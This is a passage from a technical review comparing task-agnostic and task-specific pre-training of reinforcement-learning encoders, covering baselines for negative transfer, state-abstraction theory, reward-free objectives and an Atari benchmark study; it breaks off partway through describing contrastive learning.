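# Task-agnostic and task-specific representations in pre-trained reinforcement-learning agents: in-distribution gains versus robustness

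## Pre-trained agents, their representations, and the claim at issue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most current agents are neural networks. The network converts raw input, such as the pixels of a game screen or the image from a robot's camera, into a shorter list of numbers, which the agent uses to choose its actions. This list is the agent's representation of its surroundings, and researchers call the numbers in it features.

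For years, most agents learned their features from scratch for every task. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had meanwhile begun training a large network once on broad data and then adapting it to each task. *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control* (Parisi, Rajeswaran et al., 2022) observed that work on control still mostly started from scratch. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) surveyed a surge of attempts to change that and noted that much of the research used differing experimental settings. The approach has since spread to robots, and its drawbacks are still an open question. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that further training on a single task made a pre-trained robot policy worse with unfamiliar objects, while training on many tasks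 made it better.

Recordings of a reinforcement-learning agent contain actions and rewards as well as images, so anyone who pre-trains on them has to decide whether to use the actions and rewards. The claim at issue is that features shaped by the actions and rewards of particular tasks improve performance on those tasks but stop being useful when the task changes a great deal, whereas features that describe the environment in general remain useful.

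### The decision process

An agent playing Space Invaders controls a cannon at the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of descending aliens. The game's state at each time step is the positions and motions of everything in it. The agent receives an observation (the screen), picks an action (left, right, fire), and gets a reward (points for a hit) as the game moves to its next state. A single still image does not show which way a missile is travelling, so an observation gives only part of the state. Echchahed and Castro (2025) explain in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the usual remedy in Atari games is to stack the last few frames into one input.

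A policy is the rule that takes observations to actions, usually as a probability for each action. Its aim is a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy from there, and Q(s, a) is the expected return when it first takes action a. With a missile about to land on the cannon, V is low, and Q is higher for moving aside than for staying put.

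Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this process in a form that keeps the environment, e, apart from the task, g:

- the next state follows p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, e);
- the observation follows p(oₜ | sₜ, e);
- the reward is r_g(sₜ, aₜ).

The task appears only in the reward. The aliens' appearance and the missiles' motion belong to the environment e, and they stay the same whatever the player's goal g. Values and good actions depend on both e and g. The intuitive case for general features is that knowledge of e should still apply when g changes, whereas knowledge of what scores points may not. Zhu holds that an agent meant for many tasks should acquire reusable knowledge of objects, physics and the consequences of actions, and adapt it to each task.

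### Encoders, heads and pre-training

The encoder is the part of the network that computes the representation, x = φ(o), a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The head, usually small, turns x into actions or values for one task. Pre-training fits the encoder to a broad dataset, such as recorded play from many Atari games. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on the target game, normally with a new head. During fine-tuning, an engineer can either train the encoder too or freeze it, which means holding its weights fixed so that only the head learns.

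Freezing the encoder takes little compute and protects what it has learned. Arnold and Sha (2023), in *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*, point out that when the old and new tasks differ widely, the first few updates of fine-tuning can destroy the pre-trained features. But freezing can also hurt performance, as they showed with a simple game in which a block moves right and must jump an obstacle. The best policy is to jump when the block is exactly 14 pixels from the obstacle. They made 140 versions that differed only in the obstacle's position, pre-trained an agent on half of them with reinforcement learning, and tested on the rest. With the encoder frozen, the agent did worse than one that learned from scratch.

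The agent lost points even though its frozen features contained the information it needed. A simple linear readout of them gave the distance to the obstacle to within a pixel and the right action every time. The features were poorly arranged for a head that had to learn by reinforcement. About 91% of a typical state's five nearest neighbours called for the same action as that state. When the encoder was free to adapt, this rose to nearly 99% and the agent performed well. So a frozen encoder can hurt an agent even when the new task is almost identical to the old one, and a poor score with frozen features does not by itself show that pre-training discarded information.

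### Degrees of task-specificity

A pre-training objective is task-agnostic if it uses no reward and no choice of good actions, and task-specific if it uses the actions or rewards of particular tasks. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) sorts objectives by the data they need, which gives a rough scale from task-agnostic to task-specific. An encoder trained on still images of Space Invaders can learn to fill in hidden parts of the screen, which requires features of shape and position. Video adds motion, and the encoder learns to match a frame with one from a moment later. Demonstrations add the player's actions. Behaviour cloning learns to predict those actions, which favours features such as the cannon and the missile above it. Trajectories add rewards, from which the network can estimate values.

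Many methods fall between fully task-agnostic and fully task-specific. Inverse dynamics training predicts which action was taken between two successive frames. It requires data on the actions, but not on whether they were good. A simple world model predicts future features from present ones and a series of actions. It uses no reward and does not imitate a player, but Kim and colleagues group it with the demonstration methods because it takes actions as input. The number of tasks also matters. Echchahed and Castro list reward-based versus reward-free and single-task versus multi-task as separate choices, and an encoder fitted to the rewards of fifty games is presumably less specialised than one fitted to the rewards of Space Invaders alone.

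Pre-training data can also carry information about the task. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) pre-trained Atari agents without supervision on several kinds of recordings, including random, exploratory and weak play. A skilled player's recordings mostly show the situations that skilled play leads to, so an encoder that never receives a reward may still learn something about what the reward favours. A single network can also hold both task-agnostic and task-specific features. Arnold and Sha found that the early layers of their encoders computed general information and could be frozen without loss, while the later layers held task-specific information.

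### How a new game can differ from the old one

An agent that has learned Space Invaders may meet a changed game in which:

- **the appearance differs:** the aliens are a new colour, and everything else is as before;
- **the dynamics differ:** missiles fly faster, or gravity bends their path;
- **the task differs:** the screen and the physics are the same, but points now come from surviving without firing.

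In Zhu's notation, these are changes to the observation rule, the transition rule and r_g. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit that makes such changes to real Atari games by overwriting the console's memory or the reward. It can recolour the cars in Freeway, pull the player downwards in Pong, and reward peaceful play in shooting games. Real alterations often combine these types of change. For example, the toolkit's version of Space Invaders without shields changes both the picture and where missiles stop.

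Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a change of starting state, such as a new maze layout under the old rules. Of the 55 available test environments they counted, 42 varied the starting state, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. None varied the reward alone. Layouts and colours are easier to change than goals, so researchers have had many more ways to test those changes than to test a change of task alone, which is the case that matters most to this argument.

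Large comparisons use coarser labels. An in-distribution test uses the same environments as pre-training. A near-out-of-distribution (near-OOD) test uses new environments of a similar kind. For an encoder pre-trained on Space Invaders among other games, Kim and colleagues count Assault, another shooting game, as near-OOD. Far-OOD environments have new task mechanics, as in Klax, where the player matches and stacks colours. These labels rest on a judgement about genre rather than a measured distance between games, and a step from near to far usually changes appearance, dynamics and reward together.

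It also matters whether the agent can train in the new environment. Kirk and colleagues study the zero-shot case, in which the policy gets no such training. A pre-trained encoder more often gets a new head and some training on the new game. Even if the features were learned without Klax, the new head is trained on it, and a policy that fails zero-shot may still contain features that a new head could learn from.

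### Two strengths of the claim

The weak form of the argument is that the advantage of task-specific features shrinks as the task moves away from those used in pre-training. The strong form is that on distant tasks these features make the agent perform worse than it would have without that training. Kim and colleagues describe the same experiments in both ways, writing that task-specific objectives "lose effectiveness as task distribution shifts increase" and elsewhere that they "hinder generalization under distribution shifts".

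Almost any pre-training should help less as the new task becomes less like the old one. The weak claim becomes interesting if task-specific features lose their advantage faster than task-agnostic ones do. The strong claim requires a negative number, measured against a stated baseline.

If only the weak claim holds, training on actions and rewards is at worst wasted effort for distant tasks. Under the strong claim it does harm, so an engineer who does not know what the later tasks will be should leave it out. In slides for a conference talk, Kim and colleagues advised reward-based pre-training for identical tasks, demonstrations for similar ones, and video for tasks that are unknown or may be new. Sometimes the engineer has no choice, and *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion* (2025) leaves task rewards out of its pre-training data because the later tasks are unknown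 and varied.

### Transfer gain and the choice of baseline

The transfer gain is the agent's performance after pre-training minus the performance of a stated baseline without pre-training. A negative gain is called negative transfer. To credit a gain to the pre-training objective, an experimenter has to compare agents that differ only in that objective, with the same pre-training data, network, adaptation method and amount of practice on the new game. Kim and colleagues criticize earlier comparisons for using models that differed in dataset and architecture as well as in objective.

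The remaining choice is the baseline, which has three common candidates. A frozen random encoder keeps its untrained weights while a head on top of it learns. Training from scratch also starts from random weights, but the whole network learns on the new game. A task-agnostic encoder has had general pre-training. The invented scores below, out of 100, show how much the comparison depends on the choice of baseline.

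| | In-distribution | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Score** | | | |
| Task-specific encoder | 80 | 55 | 35 |
| Task-agnostic encoder | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| Training from scratch | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Frozen random encoder | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Gain of the task-specific encoder over** | | | |
| Frozen random encoder | +70 | +45 | +25 |
| Training from scratch | +30 | +15 | −5 |
| Task-agnostic encoder | +20 | +5 | −10 |

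The weak claim holds against every baseline. The strong claim is true against training from scratch but false against the frozen random encoder, because the task-specific features still add 25 points on the far games. The difference of −10 against the task-agnostic encoder means that task-agnostic pre-training would have worked better. That is a reason to choose it instead, but the difference would be negative even if both encoders beat training from scratch by a wide margin.

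The literature does not settle which baseline is right. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, give a formal definition. Let A be a learning algorithm, S the data from the old task, T the data from the new one, and R the expected error on the new task. Negative transfer occurs when

R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T)),

that is, when the same algorithm makes larger errors with the old data than without. They insist on the same algorithm because a comparison with the best available method would blame the old data for what may be a difference between methods. Read strictly, this makes the frozen random encoder the proper partner of a frozen pre-trained one. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) extends the definition to pre-training and fine-tuning, and there the comparison is with training from scratch. An engineer deciding whether to bother with pre-training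 will want that comparison too. When the pre-trained encoder is frozen, though, the two agents differ in how many weights can adapt as well as in their history.

Whether pre-training helps also depends on how much labelled data is available from the new task. Wang and colleagues note that with none, the baseline is little better than chance and negative transfer is unlikely, while with plenty, pre-training on even a slightly different source can hurt. The result also depends on when performance is measured. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) separates the agent's initial performance on the new task from its final performance and from the time it takes to reach a threshold. Pre-training can improve initial performance while lowering final performance. Evaluations also differ in whether they count the training effort that went into pre-training, as *Curriculum Learning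 for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) explains.

Another common measure is the generalisation gap, which is the agent's return in its training environments minus its return in the test environments. Kirk and colleagues warn that an agent acting at random can have a gap of zero, and that the size of the gap may mean little when the rewards are not comparable. An agent can also have a large gap and a positive transfer gain. In the table, the task-specific encoder scores 45 points lower on far games than on familiar ones but still beats the frozen random encoder on every group.

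The choice of baseline has changed conclusions in real experiments. Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, revisited tests in which frozen encoders, pre-trained on large collections of images or video, had beaten small networks trained from scratch. They kept the original set-ups and added only random shifts of the input images to the from-scratch training. On a task called Relocate, for a simulated robot hand learning from 100 demonstrations, the plain from-scratch network succeeded 16.9% of the time and the best of three frozen encoders 47.5%, a gain of about 31 points. With shifted images, the from-scratch network reached 51.4%, about 4 points above the best frozen encoder, though this difference is smaller than the reported uncertainty in the from-scratch score.

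## Theory: what a representation can discard, and when that costs transfer

An encoder discards information when it gives two different states the same features. The agent must then behave the same way in both states, whatever head is placed on top of the encoder. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) prove this in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They also prove that for one encoder to support a policy that another cannot, it must separate two states that the other merges. Some merges are harmless because the best policy would treat the two states alike anyway. However, a merge that is harmless on one task can severely hurt performance when the agent transfers to the next.

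Well before deep learning, researchers studying state abstraction worked out which states can safely be merged. The theory treats features as labels, which two states either share or do not. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) connects this to neural networks by treating the network's features as the label and the remaining layers as the value estimator.

### Five tests for merging states

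Li, Walsh and Littman arranged the known kinds of abstraction in a hierarchy in 2006. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) applied the hierarchy to transfer. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a set of states and actions with their rewards and transitions. Each level has its own test for whether an encoder may merge two states, and the tests are easier to pass at lower levels.

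Bisimulation is the strictest test. Two states s and t may share a label if, for every action a,

- the rewards match: r(s, a) = r(t, a);
- the futures match: for every group C of merged states, the probability of moving into C is the same from s as from t.

*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a robot that washes dishes. New wallpaper in the kitchen changes neither the robot's rewards nor where the dishes end up, so the encoder can drop the wallpaper and keep the position and dirtiness of each dish. This test for what to drop compares actions by name, so it keeps mirror-image states apart even when they require mirror-image actions. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) closes this gap with a symmetry-based abstraction.

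One level down, states may merge if every action has the same value in both under every policy. Below that, the values need to match only under the best policy:

Q\*(s, a) = Q\*(t, a) for every action a.

Bisimilar states always pass this test, since equal rewards and equal futures add up to equal values, but states that pass it need not be bisimilar. Suppose one door gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, while another gives no reward but leads to a room that gives 1/γ one step later. After discounting, both doors have a value of 1, so an encoder that preserves only Q\* may merge them. If the task then changes so that the room gives no reward, the doors' values become 1 and 0, but no head that uses the merged representation can assign them different values.

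A bisimulation encoder keeps the doors separate because their immediate rewards differ, so it still works after this change. Because its condition on futures does not involve reward, a bisimulation built for one task remains valid for any new reward that gives the same value to states that were merged together. It fails when the new reward depends on something the old task ignored, such as the wallpaper.

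Of the two loosest tests, one requires merged states to share the best action and its value, and the other requires them to share only the best action. An encoder that passes the loosest test can still represent the best policy, but the agent may be unable to find it. Suppose an agent is at a fork and there is no discounting. Going left leads to a state where firing earns 10 points. Going right earns half a point immediately and leads to a state where firing earns 1. Firing is the best action in both later states, so the encoder may merge them. The best policy, going left and then firing, is still available.

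Q-learning, which updates its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, will not find that policy. It gives the merged state a single value, so the two routes differ only by the half point, and the agent goes right for a total of 1.5 points instead of 10. Walsh and colleagues note that methods which adjust the policy directly may still work. Similarly, behaviour cloning never estimates value, so its objective does not require the encoder to separate two states in which the demonstrator acted alike.

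| What merged states must share | On the task it was built for | After the reward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and futures (bisimulation) | Planning and Q-learning reach the best policy | Still safe if the new reward treats merged states alike |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Planning and Q-learning reach the best policy | No guarantee |
| The best action and its value | Planning reaches the best policy; Q-learning may not settle | No guarantee |
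| The best action only | Planning and Q-learning can both miss the best policy | No guarantee |

Every test in the table refers to a reward, so even a bisimulation encoder is specialised to some degree. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) add a stricter test, which requires the features to be enough to predict both the next observation and the reward. They prove that an encoder that passes this test also passes the bisimulation test, and that one that passes the bisimulation test also preserves Q\*. Neither converse holds in general. When each observation shows the full state, an encoder from which the observation can be reconstructed meets all of these conditions and suits any reward, because it merges no states.

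Ni and colleagues also worked out where common training methods end up if training fully succeeds. Ordinary value learning gives an encoder that preserves Q\*. Methods that add a loss for predicting the next features reach the bisimulation level. Several methods that reconstruct observations reach the stricter one. The move from values to bisimulation requires surprisingly little. If the values are right and the features predict their own successors, the reward follows by rearranging the definition of Q:

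r = Q(z, a) − γ E[max Q(z′, a′)],

where z is the current feature vector, z′ the next one, and the maximum runs over the next action a′. A task-agnostic loss added to a task-specific one can thus preserve more than values alone. Used by itself, the same loss can preserve nothing, because an encoder that outputs a constant predicts its next output perfectly.

### A two-bit example

A game small enough to solve by hand shows where the trade-off comes from. In each round, the agent's state consists of two independent fair bits, a position x and a colour c. The agent picks an action, 0 or 1, and the round ends. Task A gives a reward of 1 if the action equals x, Task A′ if it differs from x, and Task B if it equals c.

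An encoder that keeps only x allows a perfect score on both A and A′, since a new head for A′ can reverse the answer. Without retraining, the old head would score 0 on A′, so a policy can fail completely even when its features contain everything the task requires. On task B, x carries no information about c, so no head can score above chance (0.5).

A one-bit encoder trained by reconstruction instead has to restore both bits from one, so it can get one right every time but must guess the other. If colour fills more of the screen than position, a mistake in colour adds more to the reconstruction error, and the best encoder keeps c. With c alone, an agent can score 1.0 on B but only 0.5 on A and A′. An encoder with room for two bits can keep both.

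| Encoder | A | A′ | B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keeps x | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Keeps c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One bit, set at random for each state (average) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Keeps both bits | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The 0.5 on task B has two separate causes. The first is limited capacity. A single bit cannot hold both x and c, so any one-bit encoder that is perfect on A is useless on B. The second is the lack of a training signal for c. If the encoder has a second bit but is trained only on A, every encoder that keeps x scores 1.0 on A, whether or not it keeps c. Because the reward is the same either way, c may survive only by accident, for instance because the random initial weights pass it through.

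A larger network removes the capacity limit but doesn't supply the missing training signal. Training on A and B together or adding a reconstruction loss supplies that signal, but neither helps a one-bit encoder. Modern encoders output hundreds of numbers, which suggests that the missing signal is usually the more serious problem. Capacity still matters when the observation is a detailed image and most of the detail is useless.

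The weak claim holds in this game, since the x-encoder scores 0.5 higher than the c-encoder on A and 0.5 lower on B. The strong claim also holds if the encoder stays frozen, because training from scratch on B reaches 1.0, twice the score of the frozen x-encoder. Even a frozen random encoder does better on average. Of the 16 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to the four states, two allow a score of 1.0 on B, eight allow 0.75 and six allow 0.5, for an average of about 0.69. Training on A makes the encoder worse for B than no training, because its only bit stores something irrelevant to B. Unlike a one-bit encoder, a wide random network may well keep most of its input, so the size of this deficit is weak evidence about real encoders.

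The two-bit toy game also leaves out poorly arranged features, which hurt the frozen encoder in Arnold and Sha's jumping game. In the toy game, a head can always use whatever information the representation keeps.

### Fitting one value function or many

Real networks usually estimate value as a weighted sum of learned features. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) starts from a degenerate case in which the representation only has to support the value function of one policy. A single feature is then enough, the value itself with a weight of 1. This feature fits the value function perfectly but discards everything else about the state.

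They propose a broader standard. For an encoder φ, let V̂ᵠ be the closest approximation to the value function of policy π that a linear head can produce. The encoder's error is the worst case over all policies:

L(φ) = max over π of ‖V̂ᵠ − V‖².

There are too many policies to check them all, but Bellemare and colleagues prove that the maximum always occurs at one of a subset of value functions, which they call adversarial value functions. Each is the value function of a policy that maximises a weighted sum of the states' values, where each state's weight is positive or negative. Such a policy earns as much as possible from some states and as little as possible from others. A world of n states has at most 2ⁿ of these functions, which is still too many to enumerate.

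A practical version replaces the worst case with an average over a chosen set of value functions. The best d features are then the set's top d principal components, the directions in which its members vary most. If none of the chosen value functions depends on colour, colour contributes no variation, so the encoder receives no training signal to represent it.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of four connected rooms with 104 positions and a goal. They trained networks with 16 features to predict the value function of a single policy that moved at random, the value functions of 1,000 randomly generated fixed policies, or 1,000 adversarial value functions. Features from the single value function captured roughly the distance to the goal and little else. Features from the 1,000 random policies were even poorer, because almost all such policies avoid the goal. Only the adversarial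 set produced features that represented the rooms and the paths between them.

They then had an agent learn to reach the goal using pre-trained features. The agent did not learn a good policy with features from the single value function, even when given more of them. With features from the adversarial set, it did about as well as with proto-value functions, a classic set of features computed from the environment's transitions without reward.

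This result supports only part of the argument for general features. The single-value features failed even though the reward never changed, because they could not represent the values of the better policies the agent had to pass through to reach the best one. The features that worked still came from predictions of reward. They differed from the features that failed in the variety of those predictions, and the 1,000 random policies show that making many predictions is not enough if they lack variety.

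### Reward-free objectives that lose what control needs

Leaving rewards out of pre-training does not make an encoder general. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, examined three reward-free objectives and found that two of them can discard information that an agent needs. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. With Z for the features and A for the action, the objectives maximise:

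- **forward information**, I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ): the current features and action should predict the next features;
- **state-only information**, I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ): the current features alone should predict features k steps later;
- **inverse information**, I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ): the features before and after should reveal which action the agent took.

Rakelly and colleagues call an objective sufficient for a set of rewards if every encoder that maximises it preserves Q\* for each reward in the set. They prove that forward information is sufficient for all rewards, because features that predict everything predictable about the future also predict the return under any reward. They assume that the agent observes the full state, the data cover every state, and the models fit perfectly.

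It also assumes that the reward depends only on the state, and the two-bit game shows why this matters. Suppose that fresh random bits appear each round and the screen never shows whether the last answer was right. Nothing then predicts the next state, so forward information is zero for every encoder. A constant encoder scores as well as any other on this objective, but it cannot support play above chance on A or B. If the screen instead displays the result of each answer for both tasks, an encoder has to keep x and c to predict it. A reward-free objective can preserve what matters for a later task only if the agent observes the relevant consequences of its actions.

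Inverse dynamics training can discard information the agent needs to act optimally. Suppose action 0 leads to a high-reward state from s₀, action 1 does so from s₁, and the encoder merges s₀ and s₁. The merged representation and the next state still determine which action the agent took, so the encoder maximises the objective. But the agent must now act the same way in both states, so it chooses correctly in only one and earns 0.5 where the optimum is 1.0. Also training the encoder to predict immediate reward does not help if s₀ and s₁ give the same reward. State-only training can fail similarly because, under random actions, two states can lead to the same distribution of next states but need opposite actions to reach the reward.

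To test whether this matters in practice, Rakelly and colleagues used a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They pre-trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and trained agents on their outputs. The paddle does not control the fruit, so an encoder can do well at inverse training without representing it. The inverse-trained encoder did lose information about the fruit's position, and its agent learned more slowly and reached a lower score. In a variant where the agent also had to open a gripper, the state-only encoder predicted about as well as chance whether the gripper was open. In both games, forward training did at least as well as learning from the reward alone.

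Rakelly and colleagues then added ten coloured circles to the background, redrawn at random at every step. Agents trained from pixels by reinforcement learning alone did poorly, and the encoders from the insufficient objectives did even worse than they had without the circles. In these tests, a well-chosen general objective beat learning from the reward alone, even on the task that the reward defined. However, the games were small, and the experiments varied the objective without moving trained agents to a new reward.

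### What competence at many goals requires

Task-specific training can also produce general knowledge if the tasks are varied enough. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest formal result on this. It proves that any agent competent at a sufficiently rich set of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whether or not anyone built one into it.

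The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules do not change over time, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it observes the full state.
- The agent takes a goal as input and follows a fixed, non-random policy for it.
- Goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences.
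- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Write P for the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the agent's choices alone, one can then compute an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability one half and an agent within 10% of the best success rate, the bound is about 0.24 when goals have up to 11 subgoals and 0.07 when they have up to 101, so longer plans require a more accurate model.

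The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices between goals. To find how often a door opens when the agent pushes it, an experimenter can offer the agent two goals that each require 100 pushes. One requires the door to open at most 40 times, and the other requires it to open more than 40 times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal, and its first action shows which it has chosen. The experimenter then raises the threshold from 40 until the choice flips, and the threshold at that point gives the probability. Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the proof's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

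A second theorem shows, however, that an agent's policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities if the agent is optimal only at goals it must achieve with its next action. An agent for task A in the two-bit game is an example.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions, extending it to agents that act at random and agents that observe only part of the state. It also reduces the number of goals at which the agent must be competent, though that number still grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

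These theorems weaken any argument that training on tasks in itself harms general knowledge, but they do not show that ordinary task-specific pre-training is safe. An agent trained on fifty Atari games has learned one goal in each of fifty environments, whereas the theorem requires many goals in the same environment. The theorem also locates the model in the policy as a whole, so some of the knowledge could be in the layers that an engineer discards when attaching a new head. Richens and colleagues caution that the model's presence does not show that the agent uses it to plan.

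The theorem covers new goals under unchanged rules. Combined with earlier work by Richens and Everitt, it implies that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge. For example, if two variables rise and fall together, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which one drives the other, until someone alters one of them. Far-OOD tests usually change the environment along with the task, so even an agent that passes every test in the theorem could fail them.

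### The cost of keeping everything

The opposing argument starts from how much forward information requires an encoder to keep. An encoder that must predict everything predictable has to represent the clock on the kitchen wall as faithfully as the dishes. Rakelly and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can discard random noise but cannot distinguish relevant details from irrelevant ones, and they conjecture that no smaller representation would suffice for every task. If so, any encoder that suffices for every reward has to keep every predictable detail of the scene.

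When an encoder's capacity is limited, irrelevant detail replaces useful detail, as colour replaced position in the two-bit game. Irrelevant detail also makes the head harder to train, even when capacity is ample. An encoder that keeps x together with ten useless bits produces 2,048 different labels, and a head that learns a separate answer for each label needs experience with all of them. If the encoder keeps only x, the head has two answers to learn.

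Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a bound on how well a linear head can learn the values of a fixed policy from n sampled returns. They split the error in two. Approximation error is the part of the value function that no weighting of the features can express. Estimation error comes from having too few samples to find the right weights, and it depends on what they call the effective dimension:

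d_eff = S · maxᵢ ‖P_Φ eᵢ‖²,

where S is the number of states, eᵢ is the function that is 1 in state i and 0 everywhere else, and P_Φ projects a function onto what the features can express. If the features can single out one state from all the others, the effective dimension is S, and samples from elsewhere reveal nothing about that state. At best it equals the number of features, k. The number of samples that the bound requires grows in proportion to it.

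The most general encoder possible gives each state its own feature. It has no approximation error for any reward, but the number of samples it needs is proportional to the number of states, because nothing learned in one state carries over to another. An encoder can therefore preserve everything and still transfer badly when the new task provides few samples. Le Lan and colleagues found that effective dimension tracked the performance of existing value-based agents on Atari games.

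Using fewer features lowers the estimation error but guarantees that a linear head will fail on some reward. In matrix form, the values of a fixed policy satisfy V = r + γPV, where P now stands for the table of transition probabilities under that policy. Any pattern of values V is therefore produced by some reward, r = V − γPV. If the encoder has fewer features than there are states, some patterns have no component that the features can express, and the best linear head for those rewards predicts zero everywhere. For features taken from the successor representation, which records how often each state leads to each other state, Le Lan and colleagues identify the approximate worst case as a reward aligned with the first direction the encoder left out. A deeper head can overcome this limit, but it cannot separate states that the encoder has merged.

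A good task-specific encoder makes later tasks easier to learn when they resemble the earlier ones. Walsh and colleagues propose solving several source tasks, finding which variables matter in each, and keeping every variable that mattered in at least one. Their example is a grid world whose state includes a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. Without abstraction, the agent faces d² combinations of colour and counter at every position. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action removes the counter and leaves d combinations. One that preserves only the best action and its value also removes the colour, leaving one. Both are safe, but preserving the best action alone also removes one of the two position coordinates, and planning on what remains gives a suboptimal policy. The guarantee on new tasks requires many source tasks, and Walsh and colleagues warn that the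 chosen variables may not suffice when the sources are few or the new task is rare.

Some methods compress further by using information about behaviour. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights each state by how often a particular policy visits it. In one example, this reduces an infinite chain of states to a single abstract state if the policy always moves right, but not if it always moves left. The compression depends on which policy generated the data, so a change of policy can undo it even if the task stays the same.

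Supporters of world models generally do not require them to be complete. Zhu, who argues for reusable knowledge of the environment, writes that a world model need not capture every aspect of it. Under the value equivalence principle, which *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) restates, a model only has to give the right value updates for a set of policies and value functions that someone has to choose. A small set makes the model task-specific even though it predicts the future, and a larger set requires the model to capture more of the environment.

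In the two-bit game, that choice depends on how likely each later task is. If the later task is A with probability p and B otherwise, the encoder that keeps x allows an expected score of p + (1 − p)/2, and the one that keeps c allows (1 − p) + p/2. Keeping x is better whenever p exceeds one half. At p = 0.9 the scores are 0.95 and 0.55, so using the reconstruction encoder, which keeps c, would lower the expected score by 0.40 to protect against a task that comes up 10% of the time.

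## A controlled comparison of pre-training objectives on Atari games

In the two-bit game, an encoder trained for one task was perfect on that task and useless on the other. The trade-off is rarely so extreme in real encoders, and only experiments can show how large it is. In the most direct experiment, Kim and colleagues (2024) pre-trained the same network on the same recordings with twelve different objectives, froze the resulting encoders, and tested them on 65 Atari games. No one appears to have repeated the whole comparison since, although the project's public repository, dojeon-ai's *Atari Pre-training Benchmark (Atari-PB)*, supplies the code, the data and the main trained networks.

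### One network and one set of recordings

The recordings show DQN agents, an early kind of deep Q-learning agent, learning to play. For each of 50 games, Kim and colleagues took 10,000 steps from each of ten early stages of each of two training runs, for a total of 200,000 steps per game and 10 million in all. The play ranges from nearly random to reasonably good.

The main part of the network is a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network common in computer vision. It takes four stacked grey-scale frames of 84 by 84 pixels and computes 2,048 features at each point of a 6-by-6 grid. Further layers pool these features over the grid and compress them to 512 numbers, and a last layer computes the output from those numbers. After pre-training, Kim and colleagues froze the ResNet, reset the later layers, and trained them separately on each test game. The ResNet is therefore the encoder, and the head is a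 small network rather than a single linear layer.

The encoder turns 28,224 pixel values into 73,728 features, so if it loses information that a later game needs, the cause is more likely to be a missing training signal than too few features.

The in-distribution test uses the 50 games from pre-training. The near-OOD test uses ten other games from the same genres, including Assault, Pong and Seaquest. The far-OOD test has five games:

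- Basic Math, which sets arithmetic problems;
- Human Cannonball, where the player has to judge a projectile's flight;
- Klax, with its stacking of colours;
- Othello, the board game;
- Surround, where the player must avoid the trails that both sides leave behind.

Kim and colleagues adapted every encoder to every game in two ways. In the cloning test, the new head learned to copy an expert from 50,000 recorded frames. In the online test, the head learned by reinforcement, using Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. It learned from 50,000 steps of its own play, which is very little practice for an Atari game.

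### What each objective trains the encoder to do

**Contrastive learning from images.** CURL, short for Contrastive Unsupervised Representations for Reinforcement Learning, starts from one stack of frames and makes two altered copies, each shifted by a few pixels and slightly changed in brightness. The network turns one copy into a vector y. A second network, whose weights slowly follow those of the first, turns the other copy into a vector q⁺. The loss is

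L = −log [ exp(y · q⁺) / Σⱼ exp(y · qⱼ) ],

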